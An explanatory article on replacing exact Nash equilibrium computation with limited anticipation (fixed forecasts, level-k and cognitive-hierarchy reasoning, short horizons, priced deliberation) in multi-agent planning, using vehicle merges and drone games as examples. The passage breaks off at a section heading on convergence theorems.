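# Limited anticipation as a cheaper substitute for Nash equilibrium in multi-agent planning

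## What a Nash equilibrium asks of a planner, and what it costs to compute

Multi-agent planning is the problem of choosing actions when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Drivers face it at junctions, and card players face it when they bet. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own plan. Computing one can take longer than the agents have, so planners often limit how far they anticipate each other. They predict the others with a fixed rule, reason through only a few rounds of response, or look only a few steps ahead. How much they lose depends on the game and on how "close to equilibrium" is defined.

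### Two cars at a merge

A car on a motorway ramp and a car in the main lane are about to reach the same stretch of road at the same time. The *state* of this game is the position and speed of both cars. Every half second, each car chooses an *action*, here an acceleration, without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions determine the next state. Each car has a *utility* (or payoff), a number that scores the encounter for that car. Progress raises it, hard braking lowers it, and a collision lowers it much more. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps that count, such as ten steps for five seconds of driving. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2000), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, build their general model from the same parts but also let chance influence the next state.

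A *plan* gives an action for every state and every number of steps remaining. It may randomise between actions, in which case game theorists call it mixed. Write $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the utility that agent $i$ can expect when it follows plan $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. A *best response* is the plan that is best for one agent while the plans of all the others stay fixed:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} \; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

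A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans $\pi^*$ in which each plan is a best response to the rest:

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every plan } \pi_i$$

In a simplified version of the merge, each car makes one decision, to go or yield, and utilities are scaled from 0 (collision) to 1 (free passage). Each cell lists the main-lane car's utility first.

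| | Ramp car goes | Ramp car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-lane car goes** | 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.6 |
| **Main-lane car yields** | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In two of the equilibria, neither car randomises, and one goes while the other yields. In the third, which is mixed, each car goes with probability one half. Each car's expected payoff is then 0.5, and they collide a quarter of the time.

When play unfolds over time, some Nash equilibria rest on threats that no sensible agent would carry out. Let the ramp car decide first, in full view of the main-lane car, and let the main-lane car's plan be to go whatever happens. The ramp car's best response is to yield, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the ramp car pulled out anyway, the main-lane car would do better to brake (0.6) than to collide (0). A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such plans. It remains a Nash equilibrium from every point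 the game could reach, including points that the agents do not expect to reach:

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^* \mid s, t) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^* \mid s, t) \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ every } \pi_i, \text{ every state } s \text{ and every number } t \text{ of steps left}$$

Here the only subgame-perfect outcome is that the ramp car goes and the main-lane car makes room.

One way to look for an equilibrium is *iterated best response*. It starts from some set of plans and goes through the agents repeatedly, replacing each one's plan with a best response to the others' latest plans. If the plans stop changing, each is a best response to the rest, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Each step is an ordinary single-agent planning problem, but the plans may never stop changing. If both cars in the table start with "go" and revise at the same moment, both switch to "yield", then both switch back,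 and so on forever. If they revise in turn, the first to revise yields and the plans stop changing, so the arbitrary order of revision determines which car gets 1.0 and which gets 0.6. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds is a form of limited anticipation, close to what a level-k agent does with its fixed starting forecast.

### What the planner has to assume

Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, break Nash equilibrium into three conditions: agents act on expectations about each other, they respond optimally to those expectations, and the expectations are correct. The last condition is the hardest for a planner to meet, because the planner needs a way to obtain correct expectations.

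To calculate an equilibrium, the planner needs the other agents' utilities. A car approaching a merge has no direct measure of how much the other driver minds braking. Even the planner's own utilities may be uncertain. Gui and Taşkesen give the example of a retailer who sees the profit only at the posted price, not what another price would have earned that day. If the planner guesses the utilities wrong, it computes an equilibrium of a different game. Small errors can matter, because a slight change in the utilities can shift an equilibrium abruptly.

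The planner also needs enough computing time to find the equilibrium, and it has to assume that the other agents find it too. If an agent computes the exact equilibrium and then meets a driver who has not worked out anything, its plan is a best response to behaviour that will not occur.

When a game has several equilibria, the players also need to choose the same one. In the merge table, suppose the main-lane car plays its part of the equilibrium in which it goes first, while the ramp car plays its part of the equilibrium in which the ramp car goes first. Both go, and they collide, although each has correctly computed a Nash equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues address this with a *selection function*, a rule for picking one equilibrium when there are several, which both players must use. In the version of their algorithm that relies on random sampling, the players must also share a copy of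 the program, including its random draws. This is reasonable to require within a fleet under one operator, but two cars from different manufacturers have no such arrangement.

The difficulty disappears in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, each player gets the same utility in every equilibrium, and if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, those strategies also form an equilibrium. A merge is not zero-sum, since both cars lose from a collision.

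### How close is close?

A method that takes less computation will rarely find an exact equilibrium, so researchers need to measure how far its solution is from one. They use at least three measures, which can give very different results.

The most direct measure is the *distance between actions*, which is how much the accelerations chosen with limited anticipation differ from those at equilibrium. Using it requires knowing the equilibrium and, if there are several, choosing one to measure from. It can also mislead, because a tiny change in action, such as entering a gap a fifth of a second early, may determine whether a car merges or crashes.

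*Deviation gain* is the most that any agent could gain by changing its own plan alone:

$$g(\pi) = \max_i \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right]$$

$g(\pi)$ is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. A set of plans with $g(\pi) \le \epsilon$ is an *ε-approximate* equilibrium. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the same quantity under the name maximum regret. It is convenient because we can compute it from one best response per agent, without knowing the equilibrium.

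The third measure is *outcome quality*, for instance the agents' total utility. The *price of anarchy* is the best total that any set of plans could achieve, divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the merge table, the best total is 1.6 and the worst equilibrium, the mixed one, has a total of 1.0, so the price of anarchy is 1.6. Judging a substitute for equilibrium requires a different comparison, between the substitute's total and the equilibrium's.

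A small deviation gain does not imply a similar outcome. In a narrower merge, for example, a car that stops blocks the road for both, so the other car gains almost nothing by rolling up to the blockage.

| | Ramp car rolls | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-lane car rolls** | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0 |
| **Main-lane car stops** | 0, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

Rolling is better whatever the other car does, so the only equilibrium is that both roll, for a total of 2. Suppose a planner instead returns "both stop", for a total of 0. By the usual standard this is still an excellent approximate equilibrium, because either car would gain only 0.01 if it alone switched to rolling.

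A method that misses the equilibrium can also leave every agent better off. Suppose two cars get 0.90 each if both leave room for each other and 0.10 each if both close up. If only one closes up, it gets 0.91 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to close up. When both leave room, either car could gain only 0.01 by deviating, and each gets nine times its equilibrium payoff. A report of a small deviation gain should therefore include the agents' payoffs as well.

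### What an equilibrium costs

The natural method for a game with a known end is *backward induction*, which Kearns and colleagues set out step by step. The planner starts with one step left. For every state, it treats the utilities as a small table like the ones above and picks an equilibrium of that table. It then goes back one step and builds a new table for each state, where each entry is the immediate utility plus the value of the equilibrium already chosen for the state that follows. It picks an equilibrium of each new table and continues back to the present. Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting plans form a Nash equilibrium from any start state. The same induction covers every number of steps remaining, so the plans are subgame-perfect.

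Running time grows with the square of the number of states, which rises quickly as cars are added. If each car's position is divided into 100 cells and its speed into 20 levels, one car has 2,000 states, two have 4 million joint states, and three have 8 billion. Kearns and colleagues also give a version that avoids listing every state. It samples $m$ possible successors of the present state, then $m$ successors of each of those, down to the horizon $T$, which produces a tree of size $m^T$. With ten samples per step, a ten-step horizon means ten billion branches and a five-step horizon means a hundred thousand, so it is tempting to shorten the look-ahead.

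Both methods also have to find an equilibrium of the table at each state. This takes almost no time with two cars that have five accelerations each, but ten such cars give almost ten million combinations at a single state. A planner that compares whole sequences of ten accelerations instead of working state by state needs a table with almost ten million rows for one car alone. Complexity theory suggests that finding an equilibrium is hard for large tables.

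Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if mixed plans are allowed, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. It relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and, as the mathematics magazine Plus explains in *elusive equilibria*, nobody knows an efficient way to find Brouwer's fixed points either. Because a solution always exists, complexity theorists place the problem in a class called PPAD instead of calling it NP-hard. The model problem for PPAD can be pictured as a building in which every room has at most one door in and one door out. A route that starts in a room with only a door out must end somewhere, and the task is to find such an end. You can always see the next door, but the number of rooms may be exponential in the length of the building's description, and nobody has found a general shortcut.

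Finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even with two players. If a method could find one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table, then every problem in the class PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. This is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but not a proof, because nobody has shown that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time method. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, take it as evidence that in some games agents would need prohibitively long to converge to equilibrium by any route, including learning. With three players, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for a wider class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

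Approximate equilibria can also be hard to compute. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) reports that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved PPAD-completeness for exponentially small $\epsilon$, and that Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness to $\epsilon$ that shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. For a fixed $\epsilon$ in two-player games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives the running time of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm as $n^{O(\log n/\epsilon^2)}$, where $n$ is the number of actions per player. With 100 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is about 460, ignoring the constant factor in the exponent. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that for some small fixed $\epsilon$ no algorithm can be much faster, assuming that End-of-the-Line, the search problem that defines PPAD, takes nearly exponential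 time.

What can one guarantee in polynomial time, then? A 2006 algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou achieves $\epsilon = 0.5$ with utilities between 0 and 1, and it needs only two best responses:

1. Pick any action for player 1.
2. Let player 2 best respond to it.
3. Let player 1 best respond to that.
4. Have player 1 mix its two actions half and half, while player 2 keeps its response.

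Player 1 now plays a best response half the time, so it can gain at most one half by deviating. Player 2's action is a best response to the action player 1 plays the other half of the time, so the same bound holds for player 2. Two rounds of anticipation therefore guarantee this bound in every two-player game, however large. The bound is weak and has improved slowly, to 0.382 in 2007 and then to 0.364, 0.3393 and one third.

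### What changed in 2026

In October 2026 Li and Li lowered the guarantee below one-third, to about 0.3095, for all two-player games. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. Jaillet and Farina reached about 0.293 for *symmetric* games, in which the players have the same actions and interchangeable roles.

These results advance the theory but are of little use at a merge. The guarantees are stated as fractions of the whole range of utilities, and on the road the collision penalty determines that range. Suppose free passage is worth 10, braking 4 and a collision −1,000. Then 0.3095 of the range is about 313 units, so plans with a 30% chance of a collision that one car could have avoided by braking would still meet the guarantee.

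The standard polynomial-time guarantee weakens as players are added. For $k$ players it is $\epsilon = 1 - 1/k$, which is 0.9 for ten, while any set of plans achieves 1. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under the same assumption that Rubinstein used, for every fixed $\epsilon$ below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm achieves it. The result still holds if a fixed fraction of the players may miss the target.

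That assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, is related to a better-known one about logical satisfiability, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in the autumn of 2026, but this did not overturn the lower bounds for equilibria. Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD version already allows for savings as small as those the new algorithms make, so the refutation does not directly contradict it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) find in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many bounds that did rest on ETH survive, with slightly weaker exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis. PPAD-completeness never depended on ETH. The refutation also changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

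### Games that are easier

Two-player zero-sum games are the clear exception, because linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves them in polynomial time. But *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete again when two players face two others and the two teams' interests are exactly opposed. Approximating a solution to polynomially small error is no easier.

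*Potential games* are easier in a different way. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its action, a single function, the same for all agents, changes by exactly as much as that agent's utility. The go-or-yield table is an example, with the function equal to 0.6 when one car goes and the other yields, and 0 otherwise. If agents take turns making improving responses, the function rises each time, and in a finite game it cannot rise forever. So iterated best response always stops at an equilibrium, provided the agents do not all revise at once.

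Best-response dynamics may take a very long time to stop. Routing games, where each driver's delay depends on how many others use the same roads, are the standard example of a potential game. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium in them is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD that also has no known polynomial-time algorithm, even when delays grow only linearly with traffic. Computing subgame-perfect play in congestion games is even harder.

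## Ways of limiting anticipation

Planners reduce computation by dropping some of the requirements of a Nash equilibrium. They can forecast what other agents will do, cap the rounds of response, shorten the look-ahead, or penalize deliberation. Many planners combine several of these limits.

### Fixed forecasts

A *fixed forecast* is a prediction of the other agents' behaviour that does not change with the planner's own choice. Engineers call planning with such a forecast *predict-then-plan*. *Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026) first writes a drone race as an equilibrium problem between two drones, then replaces the opponent with a predicted path, which reduces two coupled optimisations to one.

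The planner needs everyone's current position and speed, a forecasting rule and its own utility. It does not need the others' utilities. It then repeats three steps:

1. Apply the rule to every other agent to get its path over the planning horizon.
2. Treat these paths as moving obstacles and find the plan with the highest utility.
3. Carry out the first action, observe where everyone is, and start again.

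Each pass requires one forecast per other agent and one single-agent optimisation. The agents do not have to agree on an equilibrium or go through rounds of responses that might never converge.

The simplest forecast is that every agent keeps its current velocity. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists two richer forecasts. The social force model moves pedestrians as if physical forces drew them to their goals and pushed them apart. Learned predictors return several possible paths with a probability for each. Papuc and colleagues also test a forecast in which the opponent flies the line that would be best if it had the track to itself. This forecast follows the bends, whereas a constant-velocity forecast would carry the opponent off the track, but it requires a second optimisation and a guess at the opponent's utility. Dai, Xu and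 colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level*, give nearby cars short scripts. When a car might follow any of several scripts, they plan against the most dangerous one.

None of these forecasts includes the planner's own effect on the others. Suppose the main lane is full and the ramp car predicts that every car in it will keep its speed. No gap opens in the forecast, so the ramp car stops at the end of the ramp, although a real driver might have slowed down to let it in. In dense crowds, a robot's planner can similarly find no admissible way forward, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

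One remedy is to make the forecast depend on the planner's own plan, which requires a new forecast for every candidate plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that such planners may instead drive too aggressively, because they implicitly assume that others will yield. *Stackelberg* models, which Dai and colleagues review, build in this asymmetry by having one car lead and the others respond to whatever it does.

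### A few rounds of response

A planner that uses a fixed forecast has already reasoned through one round. In the traffic models that *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) surveys, a level-0 car follows a simple rule such as keeping its speed, a level-1 car best-responds to level-0 cars, a level-2 car best-responds to level-1 cars, and so on. In general, a *level-k agent* best-responds to level-(k−1) agents, starting from a fixed non-strategic rule at level 0:

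$$\pi_i^{0} = \text{fixed rule}, \qquad \pi_i^{k} = BR_i(\pi_{-i}^{k-1})$$

The number $k$ is the agent's *order of anticipation*. Liu and Ziegler, in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, credit the model to a 1995 paper by the economist Rosemarie Nagel. Latek, Axtell and Kaminski (2009) use the same recursion, which they call *n-th order rationality*, and find each best response by simulation.

Unlike a planner with a fixed forecast, a level-k planner at level 2 or above needs the other agents' utilities to work out their responses. Its other inputs are the level-0 rule and the number $k$.

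1. Write down the level-0 plan of every agent.
2. For each agent, compute the best response to the others' level-0 plans. These are the level-1 plans.
3. Repeat on the new plans until the others' plans have reached level $k-1$.
4. Compute the planner's own best response to them and carry it out.

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (2019) describes the result of limiting anticipation as a hierarchy of nested single-agent planning problems. With two agents, this chain is short. For example, in *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020), computing a level-3 pursuer's policy requires the evader's level-2 policy, which in turn requires the pursuer's level-1 policy, so there are three best responses in all.

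With ten agents, a planner can solve far fewer problems by storing the plans it has already computed. A level-3 planner needs the level-2 plans of the nine other agents, each of which is a response to nine level-1 plans. Recomputing every prediction means solving 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 problems, whereas storing the plans at each level reduces this to 20, with ten more for each further level. *ReWAM* (2026), a driving system that learns its responses from expert demonstrations, uses a finite hierarchy of this kind because solving for a joint equilibrium would be too slow for real-time use.

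A higher level is not necessarily closer to equilibrium. If level-0 cars go in the go-or-yield table, level-1 cars yield, level-2 cars go, and the actions keep alternating at every higher level. A level-2 car and a level-1 car play an equilibrium when they meet, but two level-2 cars collide because each expects the other to yield. If level-0 cars yield instead, every level switches its action, so the starting rule matters as much as the depth.

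The alternation arises because each car is certain that the other is exactly one level below it. *CHARMS* (2025), another driving planner, makes this assumption explicitly and justifies it with findings on human overconfidence. A *cognitive hierarchy* replaces the certainty with a mixture, so that a level-k agent best-responds to a population of agents at all the lower levels. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, gives the weights. If a share $f(t)$ of the population is at level $t$, a level-k agent believes that its opponent is at level $t$ with probability

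$$\frac{f(t)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)} \quad \text{for } t < k$$

The usual choice for $f$ is a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter $\tau$ is the average level. A level-2 car then weights levels 0 and 1 in the ratio 1 to $\tau$. With $\tau = 1.5$, it assigns probability 0.40 to the other car going. Its expected payoff is 0.60 for going and 0.48 for yielding, so it goes. With $\tau = 0.8$, the probability rises to 0.56 and the expected payoffs become 0.44 for going and 0.51 for yielding, so it yields. In the plain level-k model, a level-2 car goes in both cases. In a two-agent game, the mixture roughly doubles the number of best responses to compute, because the planner needs both agents' policies at nearly every lower level.

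Liu distinguishes two readings of $k$. It can be a limit on how far an agent is able to reason, or it can describe what the agent believes about the others, in which case the agent stops at $k$ because reasoning further would be pointless. Liu proves that the two readings generally predict the same behaviour, so observing an agent generally can't show which one applies. The distinction still matters when designing a planner, because a faster computer justifies a higher $k$ if $k$ is a computing budget, whereas raising $k$ can do harm if it is a belief about other drivers. Against a level-1 car, which yields, a level-2 car goes and gets 1.0, while a level-3 car also yields and gets 0.4.

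*Truncated iterated best response* uses the same operations without assigning levels to agents. The planner runs iterated best response from the level-0 plans and stops after $k$ rounds, even if the plans are still changing. Each round requires one optimisation per agent. If all agents revise simultaneously, round $k$ produces the level-k plans. If they take turns, a single round can produce plans of different levels. In a two-car game, for example, the first car to revise responds to a level-0 plan, and the second responds to the resulting level-1 plan, so the second car is already at level 2 after one round.

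Large revisions can make the plans swing back and forth, so some planners damp the revisions. In the pursuit-evasion game in *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination* (Bouček and Flídr, 2026), each drone computes its response and then tries moving its plan all or part of the way towards it. The drone accepts the first feasible step that does not raise its own cost. Bouček and Flídr call this a heuristic and note that it does not guarantee convergence.

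### When agents cannot see everything

So far every agent has known the full state. But a ramp driver may not know whether the main-lane driver has looked in the mirror, and that uncertainty affects what each should expect of the other. For a single agent, the standard model of planning with partial information is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent receives noisy observations and keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. In an *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), the agent also keeps beliefs about the other agent's beliefs, including the other agent's beliefs about its own, and so on. In practice the nesting stops at a fixed depth, which acts as the order of anticipation.

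I-POMDPs take a great deal of computation to solve. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) attributes this to three "curses". The space of beliefs about beliefs is enormous and may be infinite. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Each level of nested beliefs makes both problems worse. One earlier approximation lists every belief the other agent could reach from a few starting points, but the list grows so fast that the method cannot plan more than a few steps ahead, even on small test problems.

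Hoang and Low's alternative, *I-POMDP Lite*, predicts the other agent as if nobody had any uncertainty about the state:

1. Pretend that both agents see the full state. Compute each one's best response to an opponent that acts at random.
2. Compute best responses to mixtures of the policies found so far, as in a cognitive hierarchy, up to the chosen depth.
3. From these policies, calculate how likely the other agent is to take each action in each state.
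4. Treat those probabilities as part of the environment, and solve an ordinary POMDP for the planner alone.

Hoang and Low call the first two steps a *nested MDP*. Their numbering starts one step later than the one used here, since their level 0 is already a best response to random play. With two agents, a state space $S$, depth $k$ and horizon $h$, the nested MDP takes time of order

$$k \cdot h \cdot |S|^2$$

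if the number of actions is fixed. Doubling either the depth or the horizon only doubles the cost.

The exact solution of the POMDP in the last step is a set of linear functions, each giving the value of one course of action for any belief. If each agent has two actions and the planner can receive two different observations, two functions become 32 after one more step of planning and about two million after the next. To limit this growth, Hoang and Low keep only one function for each belief in a finite sample, so each planning step takes polynomial time.

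The method saves computation by assuming that the other agent sees everything and believes the planner does too. This assumption can be badly wrong, as when the planner predicts that a merging driver will brake for a car in the driver's blind spot. Hoang and Low defend the assumption for agents with accurate sensors and controls, and they bound the loss from prediction errors.

Other recursive methods allow other kinds of uncertainty. In the Recursive Modeling Method, reviewed in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), an agent can be unsure of another agent's payoffs and how deeply that agent reasons. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) covers agents that hold different beliefs about which game they are in. Its method starts at the deepest layer of belief, replaces that layer with the best responses it implies, and repeats until no layers remain.

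### A shorter look-ahead

The *look-ahead horizon* is the number of future steps that an agent includes in its plan. If the encounter lasts $T$ steps and the planner looks only $H$ steps ahead, it needs some estimate $\hat V_i$ of how good the state at the cut-off is. It maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_i(s_t, a_t) + \hat V_i(s_H)$$

where $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the utility from step $t$. In *receding-horizon planning*, the agent solves this problem, carries out the first action, observes the new state and solves it again with the window moved one step forward.

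A planner with a limited horizon needs an estimate to account for everything beyond it. Without one, a car with a three-second horizon has no reason to start merging while the end of the ramp is four seconds away. A penalty that grows as the remaining ramp gets shorter would correct this, and so would a longer horizon. Bouček and Flídr's planner penalises a drone flying to a target for its remaining distance and its speed at the end of the horizon. The pursuers in their chase game have no such penalty, so nothing beyond the horizon affects their plans. To save time, each drone starts every new optimisation from its previous plan, moved forward one step with a zero acceleration added at the end.

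An agent can also obtain the estimate by planning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that if an agent plans one step ahead using the value of a policy that itself plans one step ahead, it produces a two-step plan. Repeating the construction extends the horizon, but with any finite horizon the plan is generally only an approximate best response.

A longer horizon does not always help. Dai and colleagues, whose adaptiveSeek planner combines fixed forecasts with a short horizon, found that optimising one step at a time was not enough. But if the window is too long, its later steps dominate the decision, where the forecast is least credible. In their experience, one to three seconds works well in many driving settings.

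The horizon and the order of anticipation are separate choices, which is why $k$ and $h$ appear as separate factors in Hoang and Low's formula. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) shortens only the horizon. Its agents still look for an equilibrium, but over a short window, and recompute it at regular intervals until the game ends. Conversely, a planner can optimise the whole encounter while assuming that the other cars never change speed.

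These two planners would fail differently at the same merge. A planner that finds an equilibrium over three seconds anticipates that the main-lane car may brake, but it ignores the end of the ramp if that is more than three seconds away, and more rounds of response would not fix this. A planner that uses constant-speed forecasts over the whole encounter accounts for the end of the ramp but not for the possibility that the other car will make room, even if its horizon is extended.

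### Putting a price on deliberation

A cap on rounds or steps is abrupt: an agent reasons perfectly up to the limit and not at all beyond it. Information-limited planning replaces the cap with a cost. Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, give each agent a default policy $q_i$, which describes what it would do without thinking, and charge it for departing from that default. The charge uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

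$$\max_{\pi_i} \; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \frac{1}{\beta_i} \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{q_i(a)}$$

The parameter $\beta_i$ sets how cheap deliberation is. With the others' plans held fixed, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto q_i(a)\, e^{\beta_i u_i(a, \pi_{-i})}$$

At $\beta_i = 0$ the agent follows its default, and as $\beta_i$ grows it approaches a best response. For example, a car at the merge might go or yield with equal probability by default. If the other car will yield, going is worth 1.0 and yielding 0.4. With $\beta = 2$ the car goes 77% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$ it goes 99.8% of the time. The policy at $\beta = 2$ is 0.22 bits away from the default, while always going would be 1 bit away.

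For robots that choose whole sequences of actions, Xu and colleagues approximate the solution by sampling:

1. Draw many action sequences from an agent's default policy.
2. Score each sequence against the others' current plans, and weight it by $e^{\beta u}$.
3. Take the weighted average of the sequences as the agent's response.
4. Do the same for the other agents, and repeat for ten rounds.

The amount of computation is proportional to the number of agents times the number of samples times the number of rounds. A low $\beta$ spreads the weight over many samples, so a modest number gives a stable average, but a high $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the few best sequences, and the planner has to draw many more to find them. Modelling an agent as limited therefore does not by itself ensure that its behaviour takes little computation. Xu and colleagues drew 500,000 sequences per agent in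 one experiment to make sure the policies converged.

If passing an obstacle on the left scores as well as passing it on the right, the averaging in step 3 can produce a path that runs straight into the obstacle.

Xu and colleagues still let the agents respond to each other until they reach an equilibrium among limited agents. The *Quantal Hierarchy* model of Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, also weakens the reasoning at each successive level. An agent starts with a budget $\beta$ and has

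$$\beta_k = \beta \gamma^k, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

left at depth $k$. Choices at every depth follow the same exponential rule, so they get noisier as the budget shrinks. Once it is practically zero, the agent falls back on its default. The calculation starts from that deepest level and works back to the present decision.

Evans and Prokopenko illustrate the model with a division game. A player asks for a percentage $a$ of a pie, and a "fairness calculator" accepts or rejects the request. The calculator gets $100 - a$ if it accepts and 50 if it rejects, in which case the player gets nothing. A player with an unlimited budget and $\gamma = 0$ maximises perfectly but expects the calculator to choose at random, so it asks for all 100. With $\gamma = 1$, the player works out that the calculator rejects anything above 50, and asks for 49.

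At intermediate budgets, the player allows for the calculator's mistakes. If the budget is 0.1 per percentage point, the calculator accepts a request of 49 only 52% of the time and a request of 39 about 75% of the time, so the player's best request is 39.

An unlimited budget with $\gamma = 1$ gives exact backward induction. A finite budget with $\gamma = 1$ and uniform defaults gives a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which all agents make mistakes and correctly account for each other's. With $\gamma$ below 1, each agent expects the others to reason less well than it does, as in level-k.

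The model saves less computation than it seems to, because Evans and Prokopenko stop the recursion only when the budget falls below $10^{-8}$. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, that takes thirty levels, although the budget is already down to 0.3 at depth five. A planner would need a much higher threshold. In Alaoui and Penta's model of endogenous depth of reasoning, which Evans and Prokopenko discuss, an agent reasons one level further only if the expected gain in payoff outweighs the effort of the extra thought.

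### Counting the cost

As an example, ten cars interact over forty steps of 0.2 seconds each, the time scale Dai and colleagues use in a two-car simulation. The work can be counted in *pairwise interaction terms*, each of which scores one car against one other car at one step, for instance with a collision penalty. A car needs 9 × 40 = 360 terms to evaluate one candidate plan, so one round of responses by all ten cars needs 3,600 terms if each car evaluates a single candidate.

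| Method | Steps per plan | Response rounds | Times planned | Interaction terms per candidate plan | Variables per optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response, 20 rounds | 40 | 20 | 1 | 72,000 | 80 |
| Iterated best response, 2 rounds | 40 | 2 | 1 | 7,200 | 80 |
| Fixed forecasts, redone at every step | 15 | 1 | 40 | 54,000 | 2 |

Fixed forecasts require only a quarter fewer interaction terms than twenty rounds of response, and more than seven times as many as two rounds, because cars using fixed forecasts plan forty times instead of once. If the cars using twenty rounds also replanned at every step, always looking forty steps ahead, they would need 2.9 million terms.

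The number of variables in each optimisation also affects the comparison. An iterated-best-response plan with an acceleration and a steering angle at each of forty steps has 80 variables. A car that uses fixed forecasts, as in the work of Dai and colleagues, chooses only its present acceleration and steering angle, so it has two. An optimiser that estimates slopes by changing one variable at a time must evaluate 81 candidate plans to find how to improve an 80-variable plan, but only three for a two-variable plan. Making one such improvement in every optimisation requires evaluating 5.8 million terms with twenty rounds of iterated best response, 583,000 with two rounds and 162,000 with fixed forecasts. Optimisers that calculate slopes directly narrow the gap, but a search over 80 variables also tends to need more improvements and to have more poor local optima in which it can get stuck.

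The total computation has three sources, and a planner can reduce each independently. It can reduce the number of interaction terms by shortening the horizon or ignoring distant agents. If each car tracks only its three nearest neighbours, the 54,000 terms fall to 18,000, and their number grows in proportion to the number of cars instead of its square. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of who affects whom to choose a limited number of agents as players. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) trains a neural network to make that choice, then solves for an equilibrium among the selected agents.

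A planner can reduce the number of variables without shortening the horizon by holding its controls constant over several steps, a technique called *move blocking*. Bouček and Flídr divided a 30-step plan into six blocks, which cut each drone's variables from 90 to 18. The median computing time fell by a factor of 3.6 to 9.7, depending on the type of game. Even with move blocking, three cooperating drones needed 0.24 to 0.52 seconds to compute each 20-step plan, but only 0.1 seconds were available.

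Response rounds are the hardest of the three to speed up with more hardware. Ten cars with fixed forecasts can each plan on their own computer, at 135 terms per candidate plan and step. In iterated best response, each round can start only after the previous one ends, and if the cars take turns, each car also has to wait for the one before it. The number of rounds needed to settle is also unpredictable. Solvers that update all the players together can also take unpredictably long. The one that Papuc and colleagues used took about 60 milliseconds on average but sometimes more than two seconds in complex interactions, which left the drone without a valid command.

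## Theorems on reasoning through only a few rounds of response

Each extra round of response requires another set of optimisations, so a planner needs to know how many rounds are enough. For some games, a short proof gives this number before any computation. The number depends on the *response slope*, which is how far an agent's best response moves per unit of change in the others' actions.

### When each round shrinks the error

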